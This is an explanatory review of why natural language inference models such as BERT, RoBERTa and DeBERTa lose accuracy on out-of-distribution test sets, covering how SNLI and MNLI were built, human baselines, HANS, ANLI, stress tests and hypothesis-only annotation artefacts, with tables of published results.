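# Why natural language inference models fail outside their training distribution, and what has been tried to fix it

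## What is natural language inference, and what counts as out of distribution?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one short text (the premise) implies about another (the hypothesis). A program takes the premise as true and answers *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from it, *contradiction* if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and *neutral* if the premise leaves it open.

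The task is popular because it tests understanding on its own. A translation system has to understand one sentence and produce another, so a bad translation could come from either step. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) argued that an NLI system only has to get the meanings right and pick a label.

Neural networks now pick the right label about as often as people do when the test and training examples come from the same dataset, but their accuracy drops on examples from elsewhere. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) takes this drop as a sign that the models match patterns and do little reasoning, though his NLI evidence comes from BERT, Llama-2 and models of similar age.

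The following premise and hypotheses, one for each label, come from the annotator instructions in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Hypothesis | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals and fields are outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The dogs may be puppies, and there may be a stick. |
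| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The same dogs cannot run and sit at once. |

### Everyday entailment and logical entailment

Those three labels are not defined strictly enough for formal logic, where a conclusion follows because of the form of the sentences, whatever their words mean. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives the example of "Tom is tall and thin", which formally entails "Tom is tall" because the inference holds for any two adjectives. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only once the meanings of the words are fixed. Most people conclude from "Some students managed to pass the exam" that some students failed, which does not follow in either sense but is suggested by the speaker.

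NLI datasets can contain all of these, because their labels record what annotators took to follow. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this "entailment by democracy" and point out that if people commonly make a bad inference, a model can score well by making it too. Christopher Manning defended relying on ordinary judgment in 2006, arguing that the right standard is what an awake, careful and moderately informed person would be happy to infer, and that semanticists should not be the judges. The big datasets follow Manning's approach. Papers that use strict logical entailment instead have to state this, as *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) does when it sets common-sense entailment aside.

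The everyday standard needs at least one convention, for deciding whether two sentences describe the same event. A sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific contradicts one reporting that a boat sank in the Atlantic if both describe the same event, but otherwise the pair is neutral. Bowman and colleagues noticed that neither assumption works for every pair. Annotators who always assume different events will find almost no contradictions, while those who always assume the same event must say that a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts one about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues therefore tied both sentences to a single photograph, which is why the couch example in the table counts as a contradiction.

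Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) show in *Reverse-engineering NLI* that the resulting labels cannot follow ordinary propositional logic. Suppose entailment means $a \rightarrow b$ and contradiction means $a \rightarrow \lnot b$, where $a$ is the premise and $b$ is the hypothesis. The first formula is false only when $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and the second only when $a$ and $b$ are both true. A neutral pair would need both formulas to be false, so $b$ would have to be both true and false, and no pair could ever be neutral.

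Defining the labels in terms of possible situations fixes this. The premise entails the hypothesis if $b$ holds in every situation where $a$ holds, written $\Box(a \rightarrow b)$. It contradicts the hypothesis if $b$ fails in every such situation. The pair is neutral if $a$ can occur both with and without $b$. Blanck and colleagues then consider adding the condition $\Diamond a$, that the premise is possible, since a caption describes a scene that somebody photographed.

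The added condition makes a testable difference. Without it, if $a$ contradicts $b$, then $b$ must contradict $a$; with it, the only guarantee is that $b$ does not entail $a$. The experimenters reversed 3,023 pairs that their model had correctly called contradictions. The model called 79.5 per cent of the reversed pairs contradictions and only 0.4 per cent entailments, which fits the reading with the extra condition better. But this evidence is limited, because a weaker prediction is easier to meet. Also, in a hand check of 50 reversed pairs that had turned neutral, 25 had a premise about "the man" followed by a hypothesis about "a man", an odd order that may have led the model to answer *neutral* on its own.

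### How annotators made SNLI and MNLI

Before 2015, the hand-labelled NLI datasets were too small to train a neural network on. Those from the early competitions had fewer than a thousand examples each. Bowman and colleagues built a larger one by paying about 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write examples. Workers saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The resulting Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs, with 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing.

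Annotators wrote each hypothesis to fit a label they had already been given. This kept the three labels balanced and made collection cheap, but it also left patterns of wording that reveal the label, known as annotation artefacts.

Captions are a narrow kind of English. They describe what is visible, in about 14 words on average, and they seldom involve time, belief or obligation. Williams and colleagues therefore built a successor, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), with nearly the same procedure and premises from ten sources. Five of these appear in the training data:

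- contemporary fiction
- government reports, speeches and letters
- articles from *Slate* magazine
- telephone conversations
- travel guides

The other five, which appear only in the development and test sets, are the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and a magazine about language. MNLI has about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Its test examples are split into a *matched* half, from the training genres, and a *mismatched* half, from these other five.

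Williams and colleagues also define entailment a little more loosely, calling a hypothesis entailed if it is "necessarily true or appropriate" whenever the premise is true. They presumably included "appropriate" because many things people say on the telephone are neither true nor false. The annotators saw simpler wording in their prompts. For written non-fiction, they had to write a sentence that is "definitely correct".

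For both datasets, four further annotators labelled each development and test example, and the majority of the five labels became the gold label. A single annotator's label matches the gold label 89.0 per cent of the time in SNLI and 88.7 per cent in MNLI. All five labels agree on about 58 per cent of the examples in each dataset. About 2 per cent have no majority, and standard evaluations leave those out. In MNLI, one annotator disagreed with the others about the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". Williams and colleagues print four labels for this example, of which three are *neutral* and one is *entailment*.

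### The human baseline

A single annotator gives a weak estimate of human performance, so Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, used the majority vote of five. They tested people on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks with a public leaderboard. It includes MNLI, the task researchers most often use to track progress, according to the 2020 paper that introduced the DeBERTa model. Crowdworkers practised on 20 examples, and those who got at least 65 per cent right went on to label up to 500 test examples, with five workers labelling each. The majority vote agreed with the gold label on 92.0 per cent of matched examples and 92.8 per cent of mismatched ones.

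The models in the table are BERT-large, as Nangia and Bowman reported it in May 2019, and three entries from the leaderboard as of 1 January 2022. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) reproduce those entries in *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation*, and Vega v1 is their own model.

| | MNLI matched (%) | MNLI mismatched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five crowdworkers, majority vote | 92.0 | 92.8 |
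| BERT-large | 86.7 | 85.9 |
| DeBERTa / TuringNLR v4 | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| Vega v1 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| TuringNLR v5 | 92.6 | 92.4 |

By the start of 2022, encoder models had passed the human score on the matched half and come within half a point of it on the mismatched half. The human score is based on at most 500 examples, so its standard error is more than a point. The 2022 models in the table all lie within roughly one standard error of the human score, so the order of the last few rows means little.

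SNLI has no comparable panel of five, only the 89.0 per cent figure for single annotators. The pre-BERT network in *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space* (2017) reached 88.0 per cent, and BERT-base reached 90.4 per cent in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018).

"Human level" is a generous description of these results. Nangia and Bowman call their estimate of human performance conservative because the workers had seen 20 examples, while BERT had seen 392,702. On examples where all five workers agreed, their answer was right 98.5 per cent of the time on matched text and 99.2 per cent on mismatched text, while BERT-large scored 96.4 and 90.8. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticises human baselines of this type more broadly. Some of those in SuperGLUE, GLUE's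 successor, rest on only 100 test items.

### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models

The models in that table are networks that somebody first trained on a large amount of unlabelled text and then trained again on MNLI. The second step is fine-tuning. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoder models: they read the whole input at once and turn it into a list of numbers, and a small classifier on top turns those numbers into a probability for each of the three labels. The input is the premise and the hypothesis joined into one text with a separator between them. Standard fine-tuning adjusts all the weights of the network, written $\theta$, to minimise the average cross-entropy loss over the $N$ training examples,

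$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid a_i, b_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the premise, $b_i$ the hypothesis, $y_i$ the gold label, and $p_\theta$ the probability that the model gives to that label. An example costs about 0.1 if the model gives the gold label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives it 0.1. Every example has the same weight in the average, and nothing in the formula depends on how the model arrives at its probability or on any text outside the training set.

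A prompted language model gets its task from instructions, without changes to its weights. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, a 2026 paper, includes the prompts it used with Google's Gemini. The simplest names the task, gives the two sentences and requires a one-word answer. Another includes instructions to reason step by step and to consider what a speaker would normally imply by choosing that phrasing. Prompt writers can therefore ask for a stricter or looser notion of entailment, whereas a fine-tuned encoder uses the notion in its training labels.

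The difference also affects what "out of distribution" can mean. An encoder fine-tuned on MNLI has a definite training set to compare a test example with. A prompted model may have had no NLI training set, or its pre-training text may have included the test set.

### Three kinds of out-of-distribution test set

A test example is in distribution if it comes from the same dataset as the training examples, and so was collected the same way. It is out of distribution (OOD) if it differs from them in source, domain or construction. Researchers have built OOD test sets for NLI in three main ways.

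**Domain-shift test sets** contain examples that come from a different genre or dataset than the training data but were not designed to be difficult. MNLI's mismatched half is a mild case because only the genre changes, not the writing procedure. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis went further by training models on one dataset and testing them on another. A model trained only on SNLI's photo captions might be tested on the premise "Kal tangled both of Adrin's arms, keeping the blades far away", from MNLI's fiction, with the hypothesis that Adrin's arms were tangled.

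**Controlled test sets** target one shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it. The best-known is HANS, from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). One shortcut it targets is answering *entailment* whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. That rule gives the wrong answer for the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". McCoy and colleagues generated a thousand pairs from each of their templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the templates, so a model that relies on it will do well on one half of HANS and badly on the other. They also merged *neutral* and *contradiction* into a single label, because for many of these pairs it was unclear which applied.

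**Adversarial test sets** consist of examples that fooled an existing model. To build Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave a writer a passage and a target label. The writer proposed hypotheses until the model got one wrong or the tries ran out (five in the first round, ten later). Other people then checked that the label was correct. One passage mentions the assassination of the Mexican journalist Roberto Javier Mora García, and the writer's hypothesis was that another individual "laid waste to" him. The correct label is *entailment*, but the model predicted *neutral*. The writer thought this was probably because it did not recognise the phrase. There were three rounds, and the later ones used stronger models trained partly on examples collected earlier.

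These kinds of shift overlap somewhat. ANLI is adversarial, but its premises are also passages of several sentences from Wikipedia, news, court transcripts and other sources, so a model trained on SNLI faces a change of domain too. Adversarial sets are also collected against particular models, and an example that BERT got wrong in 2019 won't necessarily cause errors in a different network.

### Where NLI models meet unfamiliar text

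Distribution shift matters outside benchmarks because people use NLI models to check text. To check a summary, a program takes the source document as the premise and each sentence of the summary as a hypothesis, and flags any sentence the document does not entail. Fact-checking works the same way, with retrieved evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis; Nie and colleagues trained on a fact-checking dataset, FEVER, in this form. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes MNLI-trained models as widely used general-purpose comparators of meaning. It uses them to compare a user's instruction with passages of untrusted text, to catch commands that an attacker has hidden there. An encoder is fast, gives the same answer every time, and only outputs labels, so it cannot be persuaded to carry out the command it is inspecting.

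In each of these applications, the input differs from the training data. MNLI's premises average 22 words, while a news article runs to hundreds, and the hypothesis comes from a summarising program or an attacker instead of a crowdworker writing to fit an assigned label. The errors a checker needs to catch can also resemble the pairs in HANS. For example, a summary that reverses who paid whom reuses nearly every word of its source, so a checker that relies on word overlap will accept it.

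## How far does accuracy fall on unfamiliar test sets?

Encoder models lose between zero and about 70 percentage points of accuracy outside their training distribution, depending mainly on the kind of test set. Random guessing scores 33 per cent on a test with three equally common labels, and some results below are lower.

### Ordinary examples from other datasets

Accuracy barely changes on a new genre if the examples were written by the same procedure. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI five times. The five runs averaged 84.3 per cent on the matched half of MNLI's evaluation data and 84.4 per cent on the mismatched half, which contains genres absent from the training data.

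Accuracy falls more when models are tested on a different dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained six models on SNLI, MNLI or both, and also tested them on a third dataset, SICK. Its 9,840 pairs describe everyday scenes, like SNLI's, but a program generated them to test constructions such as negation and relative clauses. Accuracy fell by an average of 24.9 points across all combinations of model and dataset. The table gives accuracy for the simplest of the six, a recurrent network (BiLSTM) with no language-model pre-training, and for BERT-base.

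| Trained on | Tested on | BiLSTM (%) | BERT-base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 86.1 | 90.4 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 55.7 | 75.5 |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| MNLI | MNLI | 73.1 | 84.0 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 63.8 | 80.4 |
| MNLI | SICK | 54.1 | 55.0 |

BERT lost 3.6 points when trained on MNLI's five training genres and tested on SNLI's photo captions, but 14.9 points when trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI. Pre-training helped, since the BiLSTM lost twice as much as BERT when trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI. On SICK, though, BERT scored barely higher than the BiLSTM, and training it on SNLI and MNLI together raised its score to only 59.1 per cent.

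Some of the loss on SICK comes from a disagreement about labels. SICK uses a narrower notion of contradiction than SNLI's same-scene rule, closer to the logical one. In one SICK pair, the premise describes a young child running over fallen leaves, and the hypothesis describes a young child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. SICK labels the pair *neutral*, but BERT predicted *contradiction*, as it had learned to do from SNLI. The difference in labeling doesn't explain other errors. BERT predicted *entailment* when the premise had a blond child going down a slide and the hypothesis had a child with dark hair doing so. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print only a few randomly chosen errors and don't count how many are of each type, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point loss is a real failure of inference.

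### Changing a single word

Datasets can differ in genre, construction and labelling rules all at once. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) changed as little as they could. They took premises from the SNLI training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise, such as "saxophone" with "electric guitar". Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data. Three crowdworkers checked each of the 8,193 pairs. Estimated human accuracy is higher on these pairs (94.1 per cent) than on SNLI (87.7 per cent).

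Three networks trained on SNLI lost between 22 and 33 percentage points of accuracy on the test set from Glockner and colleagues. ESIM, a recurrent network that aligns the words of the two sentences, fell from 87.9 per cent to 65.6. Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, fell from 84.7 to 51.9. About 87 per cent of the test pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered *contradiction* would have beaten every model in the experiment. ESIM scored 99.7 per cent on the synonym pairs, whose correct label is *entailment*. Glockner and colleagues suspect that it did so because the two sentences were worded almost identically, not because it had learned the synonyms.

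Accuracy on the contradictions depended heavily on which words had changed. ESIM got 96.1 per cent right when the words were colours, 21.0 per cent for ordinals such as "fifth" and "16th", and 3.3 per cent for planets, which rarely appear in photo captions. Its accuracy was 40.2 per cent on word pairs that appeared in no training contradiction, and 98.5 per cent on pairs that appeared in a hundred or more. ESIM had apparently learned pair by pair which words exclude each other. A version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of relations between words, lost only 5.1 points.

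In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) swapped words between the premise and the hypothesis. For example, if a girl is hugging her brother on a footbridge, then two siblings are on a bridge, so the correct label is *entailment*. Swapping "footbridge" and "bridge" changes the correct label to *neutral*, because the bridge in the premise might be of another type. On examples that paired a general word with a more specific one, ESIM scored 89.8 per cent before the swap and 64.8 per cent after it. Where the swap changed the correct label, ESIM scored 31.5 per cent. It often kept the label that had been correct for the original sentences.

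### Irrelevant phrases, numbers and typing errors

All of those models predate BERT, and so do the first results on the best-known collection of stress tests. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues built the collection for *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). They read a sample of MNLI examples that a leading model had got wrong, sorted them by apparent cause, and wrote programs to generate thousands of examples for six of the causes.

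| Stress test | How it works |
|---|---|
| Antonymy | Replace a word with its opposite: "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story" |
| Numerical reasoning | Change a quantity in a sentence from an algebra problem, or add "more than" or "less than" |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis |
| Length | Add "and true is true" to the premise five times |
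| Spelling | Put a typing error in one word of the hypothesis |

The added phrases are always true, so they don't change the correct label. The resulting sentences are odd, but people can still judge them. Annotators agreed with the intended label on 91 per cent of a sample from the word-overlap test and 85 per cent of a sample from the length test.

The next table gives scores for the six early models that Naik and colleagues tested, Delbari and Pilehvar's BERT-base, and a RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER. Nie and colleagues tuned their model on each test's development set, which probably raised its scores a little.

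| Test | Six early models (%) | BERT-base (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, unchanged | 63.5–74.2 | 84.3 | 90.6 |
| Antonymy | 6.3–36.4 | – | 81.6 |
| Numerical reasoning | 21.2–31.3 | 42.6 | 62.1 |
| Word overlap | 47.2–58.3 | 59.0 | 67.9 |
| Negation | 39.5–52.4 | 56.0 | 61.9 |
| Length | 48.0–63.7 | 82.3 | 88.0 |
| Spelling | 51.1–68.3 | – | 86.2 |

Pre-trained encoders can handle long premises, and RoBERTa can handle typing errors. But adding the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to the end of the hypothesis still lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by almost 29 points.

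Naik and colleagues found that the early models' extra errors on the negation test were mostly *neutral* answers, as they were on the word-overlap test. This suggests that accuracy fell because the test added words to the hypothesis that the premise did not contain. They did not find that the word "not" pushed the models towards *contradiction*. When they retrained a BiLSTM with copies of its training examples that included the test's added phrase, its accuracy on the test rose from 51.4 per cent to 68.9, but when they used "green is not red" instead, it scored 49.0.

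### Word order and sentence structure

HANS tests models on sentence pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues designed it to detect three heuristics that a model might use in place of inference. The table lists each heuristic, an example where it fails, and the accuracy of BERT-base after fine-tuning on MNLI.

| Heuristic | The premise entails... | Example where it fails | BERT when the rule is right (%) | BERT when the rule is wrong (%) |
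|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

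Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. McCoy and colleagues kept the three parts of the dataset separate, so a hypothesis in the lexical-overlap part is never an unbroken run of words from its premise. For each heuristic, they wrote ten templates, sentence patterns with slots for nouns, verbs and prepositions. They generated 30,000 examples from the 30 templates.

The dataset uses vocabulary chosen so that unfamiliar or implausible sentences could not explain a low score. Almost any noun in the dataset can plausibly be the subject or object of any verb. When an example depends on a verb's construction, such as "believed" followed by a clause, the verb appears in that construction at least 50 times in MNLI's training data.

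HANS merges *neutral* and *contradiction* into non-entailment because some pairs could reasonably get either label. One such pair has the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". The actor may have helped the judge in return, which makes the pair neutral, but the premise also suggests that he didn't, which an MNLI annotator could call a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues had models predict one of their usual three labels, then counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

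BERT scored 84 per cent on MNLI but averaged only 12 per cent on the non-entailment half of HANS, where chance is 50 per cent. It scored 0 per cent on examples that swapped the subject and object, and on non-entailed passive sentences. It did better on some other patterns, scoring 39 per cent on examples like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor". Three older networks did worse than BERT overall, and none scored above 11 per cent on the non-entailment examples for any of the heuristics HANS tests.

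People find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76 per cent on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97 per cent. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailment (75 per cent) and non-entailment (77 per cent), while nearly all of BERT's errors were on non-entailment examples. This fits the idea that BERT was using the heuristics, which give the right answer on most of the MNLI examples they apply to.

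Delbari and Pilehvar repeated the HANS test in 2025 with five training runs per model. On the non-entailment half, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) averaged 9.6 per cent and BERT-base 32.4. RoBERTa-base averaged 50.1, which is only chance level, despite scoring 87.5 per cent on MNLI. Their BERT figure is well above the one from 2019, but *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that models with similar MNLI scores can have very different HANS scores.

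### Examples written to fool a model

Controlled tests require someone to guess the model's weakness in advance. The people writing hypotheses for ANLI could try anything and immediately see whether it fooled the model, because the screen showed the probability the model gave each label. Nie and colleagues had two other people judge each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third broke any tie.

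The table gives the opponent and the results for each round.

| Round | Model the writers had to fool | Hypotheses that fooled it and passed checking (%) | Average tries per passage | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large trained on SNLI and MNLI | 18.3 | 3.4 | 1,000 |
| 2 | RoBERTa models trained on those, FEVER and round 1 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 1,000 |
| 3 | RoBERTa models trained on all of that and round 2 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 1,200 |

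In rounds 2 and 3, each turn used a RoBERTa model chosen at random from several, so the writers could not exploit the quirks of a single network. Only round 3 used passages from outside Wikipedia.

BERT-large scored 0 per cent on the round 1 test set because the set consists of examples it got wrong. The result for a model that the writers had not targeted is more informative. RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored 90.8 per cent on MNLI but 47.6 per cent on round 1. It scored 25.4 and 22.1 per cent on the two later rounds, where the writers targeted other RoBERTa models.

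Those below-chance scores come from test sets that contain only the hypotheses that fooled the target model. In the later rounds, fewer than one hypothesis in eleven did so, so a score of 22 per cent doesn't mean that writers trying to fool RoBERTa would succeed four times out of five. Scores also depend on which model the writers targeted. BERT, which is weaker than RoBERTa on MNLI, beat it on both later rounds with about 29 per cent. That is still below chance, so the examples that fooled RoBERTa were also hard for a model the writers weren't targeting. Adding the training data from all three rounds and FEVER raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the three rounds to 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4 per cent.

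Wrong labels explain little of this drop. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) reports that a linguist reviewed all 3,200 development examples and disagreed with the label on only 2 to 3 per cent. About 60 per cent of the examples required facts or a sense of what is plausible from outside the text. The inference depended on numbers in 41 per cent of round 1 examples but only 20 per cent of round 3 examples, perhaps because the later models had trained on the earlier examples. One passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis says that the film is both 41 and 15 years old. This was correct in 2019, when the hypothesis was written, but the model labelled it a contradiction.

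### Stronger encoders

Larger and better pre-trained encoders have closed much of the gap on ordinary text. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) trained three such encoders on all of SNLI and tested them on eleven other sets. DeBERTa-large scored 93.1 per cent on SNLI and 87.8 per cent on MNLI's matched half, so it lost about 5 points, compared with 15 for BERT-base.

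The paper splits the eleven test sets into an easier and a harder group. The easier group contains FEVER, SciTail (from science exams), both halves of MNLI, and part of INLI, a dataset about implied meaning. The harder group contains WANLI, COPA-NLI, INLI's implied entailments, and the three rounds of ANLI.

| Model | SNLI (%) | Easier sets, average (%) | Harder sets, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
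| RoBERTa-large | 92.6 | 76.9 | 42.6 |
| DeBERTa-base | 92.6 | 76.3 | 42.0 |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.1 | 79.5 | 48.4 |

The gap between the groups is partly a result of how they were defined, because Stacey and colleagues counted a set as harder if their baseline, GPT-4o-mini, scored below 70 per cent on it. Scores also vary widely within the groups. DeBERTa-large scored only 68.4 per cent on FEVER, one of the easier sets. But the comparison between models doesn't depend on the grouping. DeBERTa-large beat the other two by half a point on SNLI and by about six points on the harder sets, so testing on SNLI alone would not have shown most of its advantage.

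The table below lists the main results. "In distribution" is accuracy on held-out examples from the model's training dataset, or from MNLI if the model was trained on both SNLI and MNLI.

| Kind of shift | Model and training data | Test set | In distribution (%) | OOD (%) | Change (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | BERT-base, MNLI | MNLI mismatched | 84.3 | 84.4 | +0.1 | Delbari and Pilehvar |
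| Domain | BERT-base, MNLI | SNLI | 84.0 | 80.4 | −3.6 | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| Domain | DeBERTa-large, SNLI | MNLI matched | 93.1 | 87.8 | −5.4 | Stacey and colleagues |
| Domain | BERT-base, SNLI | MNLI matched | 90.4 | 75.5 | −14.9 | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| Domain | BERT-base, MNLI | SICK | 84.3 | 56.4 | −27.9 | Delbari and Pilehvar |
| Controlled | ESIM, SNLI | Single-word changes | 87.9 | 65.6 | −22.3 | Glockner and colleagues |
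| Controlled | BERT-base, MNLI | Negation stress test | 84.3 | 56.0 | −28.3 | Delbari and Pilehvar |
| Controlled | BERT-base, MNLI | Numerical stress test | 84.3 | 42.6 | −41.7 | Delbari and Pilehvar |
| Controlled | BERT-base, MNLI | HANS non-entailment (chance: 50%) | 84.3 | 32.4 | −51.9 | Delbari and Pilehvar |
| Adversarial | DeBERTa-large, SNLI | ANLI round 3 (chance: 33%) | 93.1 | 37.1 | −56.0 | Stacey and colleagues |
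| Adversarial | RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | ANLI round 3 (chance: 33%) | 90.8 | 22.1 | −68.7 | Nie and colleagues |

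## What shortcuts do the training sets contain?

An NLI label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should get about a third of examples right. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained such a classifier on SNLI in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, and it got two thirds of the test examples right.

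Given only the hypothesis, fastText, a standard text classifier that ignores word order except in pairs of adjacent words, scored 67.0 per cent on SNLI, 53.9 on the matched half of MNLI and 52.3 on the mismatched half. Always giving the most common label would score about 35 per cent. A pre-trained encoder does only slightly better than fastText. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (Nguyen, 2023) reports that ELECTRA-small, a small encoder, scored 69.4 per cent from the hypothesis alone when trained on SNLI, and 88.3 per cent with the premise as well.

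### Hypothesis-only scores on ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a recurrent network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets, which they grouped by how the pairs were made. In *elicited* datasets, people wrote each hypothesis. In *judged* datasets, people only labelled pairs that a program had put together. In *recast* datasets, a program converted annotations from another language task into NLI pairs.

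| Construction | Dataset | Most common label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) | Best published model in 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| Elicited | MNLI matched | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| Judged | SciTail | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| Judged | JOCI | 57.3 | 62.6 | – |
| Judged | ADD-1 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| Judged | SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| Judged | MPE | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |
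| Recast | SPR | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| Recast | FN+ | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| Recast | DPR | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

SNLI shows the largest gain, but crowd-written hypotheses are not the only source of the problem. On SPR, the hypothesis-only network beat every published model that used both texts. SPR's hypotheses state properties of the participants in an event, such as "Experts were sentient", and a model can label these correctly using only the fact that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, since it relies on real knowledge about the world even though the example doesn't test inference. In FN+, bad grammar is a clue to the label. A program made the hypotheses by swapping words, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". In a hand check, 88 per cent of the hypotheses that the network had correctly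 labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20 per cent of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

The four datasets with no gain are the four smallest, each with about 10,000 examples or fewer, so the network may have had too little data to learn the patterns. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found negation highly predictive of the label in SICK, one of the four.

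A low hypothesis-only score can also mislead because a model may give mostly one answer when it has no premise. On a dataset about Southeast Asian culture introduced in *SEA-NLI* (2026), two language models got F1 scores of 76 to 88 with both texts and 21 to 29 with the hypothesis alone. *SEA-NLI* treats the lower scores as evidence against simple artefacts, because random guessing would give 33.3. But if F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, a model that always answers *neutral* gets about 17, so the low scores may only mean that the models mostly repeated one label.

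Models that use the premise still score much higher on some examples than on others. Gururangan and colleagues called a test example *Easy* if their fastText classifier got it right and *Hard* if it didn't. DIIN, a pre-BERT network that compares the two texts word by word, scored 93.4 per cent on SNLI's Easy examples and 72.7 on the Hard ones. On matched MNLI it scored 87.6 and 64.1. Even 72.7 per cent is more than twice chance, so the network was clearly using the premise. The Hard examples probably also include a higher proportion of doubtful labels, since an annotator's mistake is difficult to predict from the wording.

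### Words that reveal the label

The simplest way to find these patterns is to take a word $w$ and a label $l$ and compute what share of the word's occurrences in hypotheses have that label,

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

The table gives this share for some words in part of SNLI's training set. The figures come from *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024). The last column mostly follows the explanations that Gururangan and colleagues suggest.

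| Word | Occurrences | Label | Share (%) | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 128 | Entailment | 95 | Replace a specific word with a general one |
| least | 78 | Entailment | 92 | Replace an exact number with "at least" |
| tall | 418 | Neutral | 85 | Add a plausible detail |
| birthday | 227 | Neutral | 83 | Add a plausible detail |
| Nobody | 592 | Contradiction | 93 | Deny that anyone is there |
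| naked | 248 | Contradiction | 88 | Contradict any description of clothing |
| sleeping | 1,747 | Contradiction | 84 | Contradict any activity |
| couch | 477 | Contradiction | 81 | Copy the example in the instructions |

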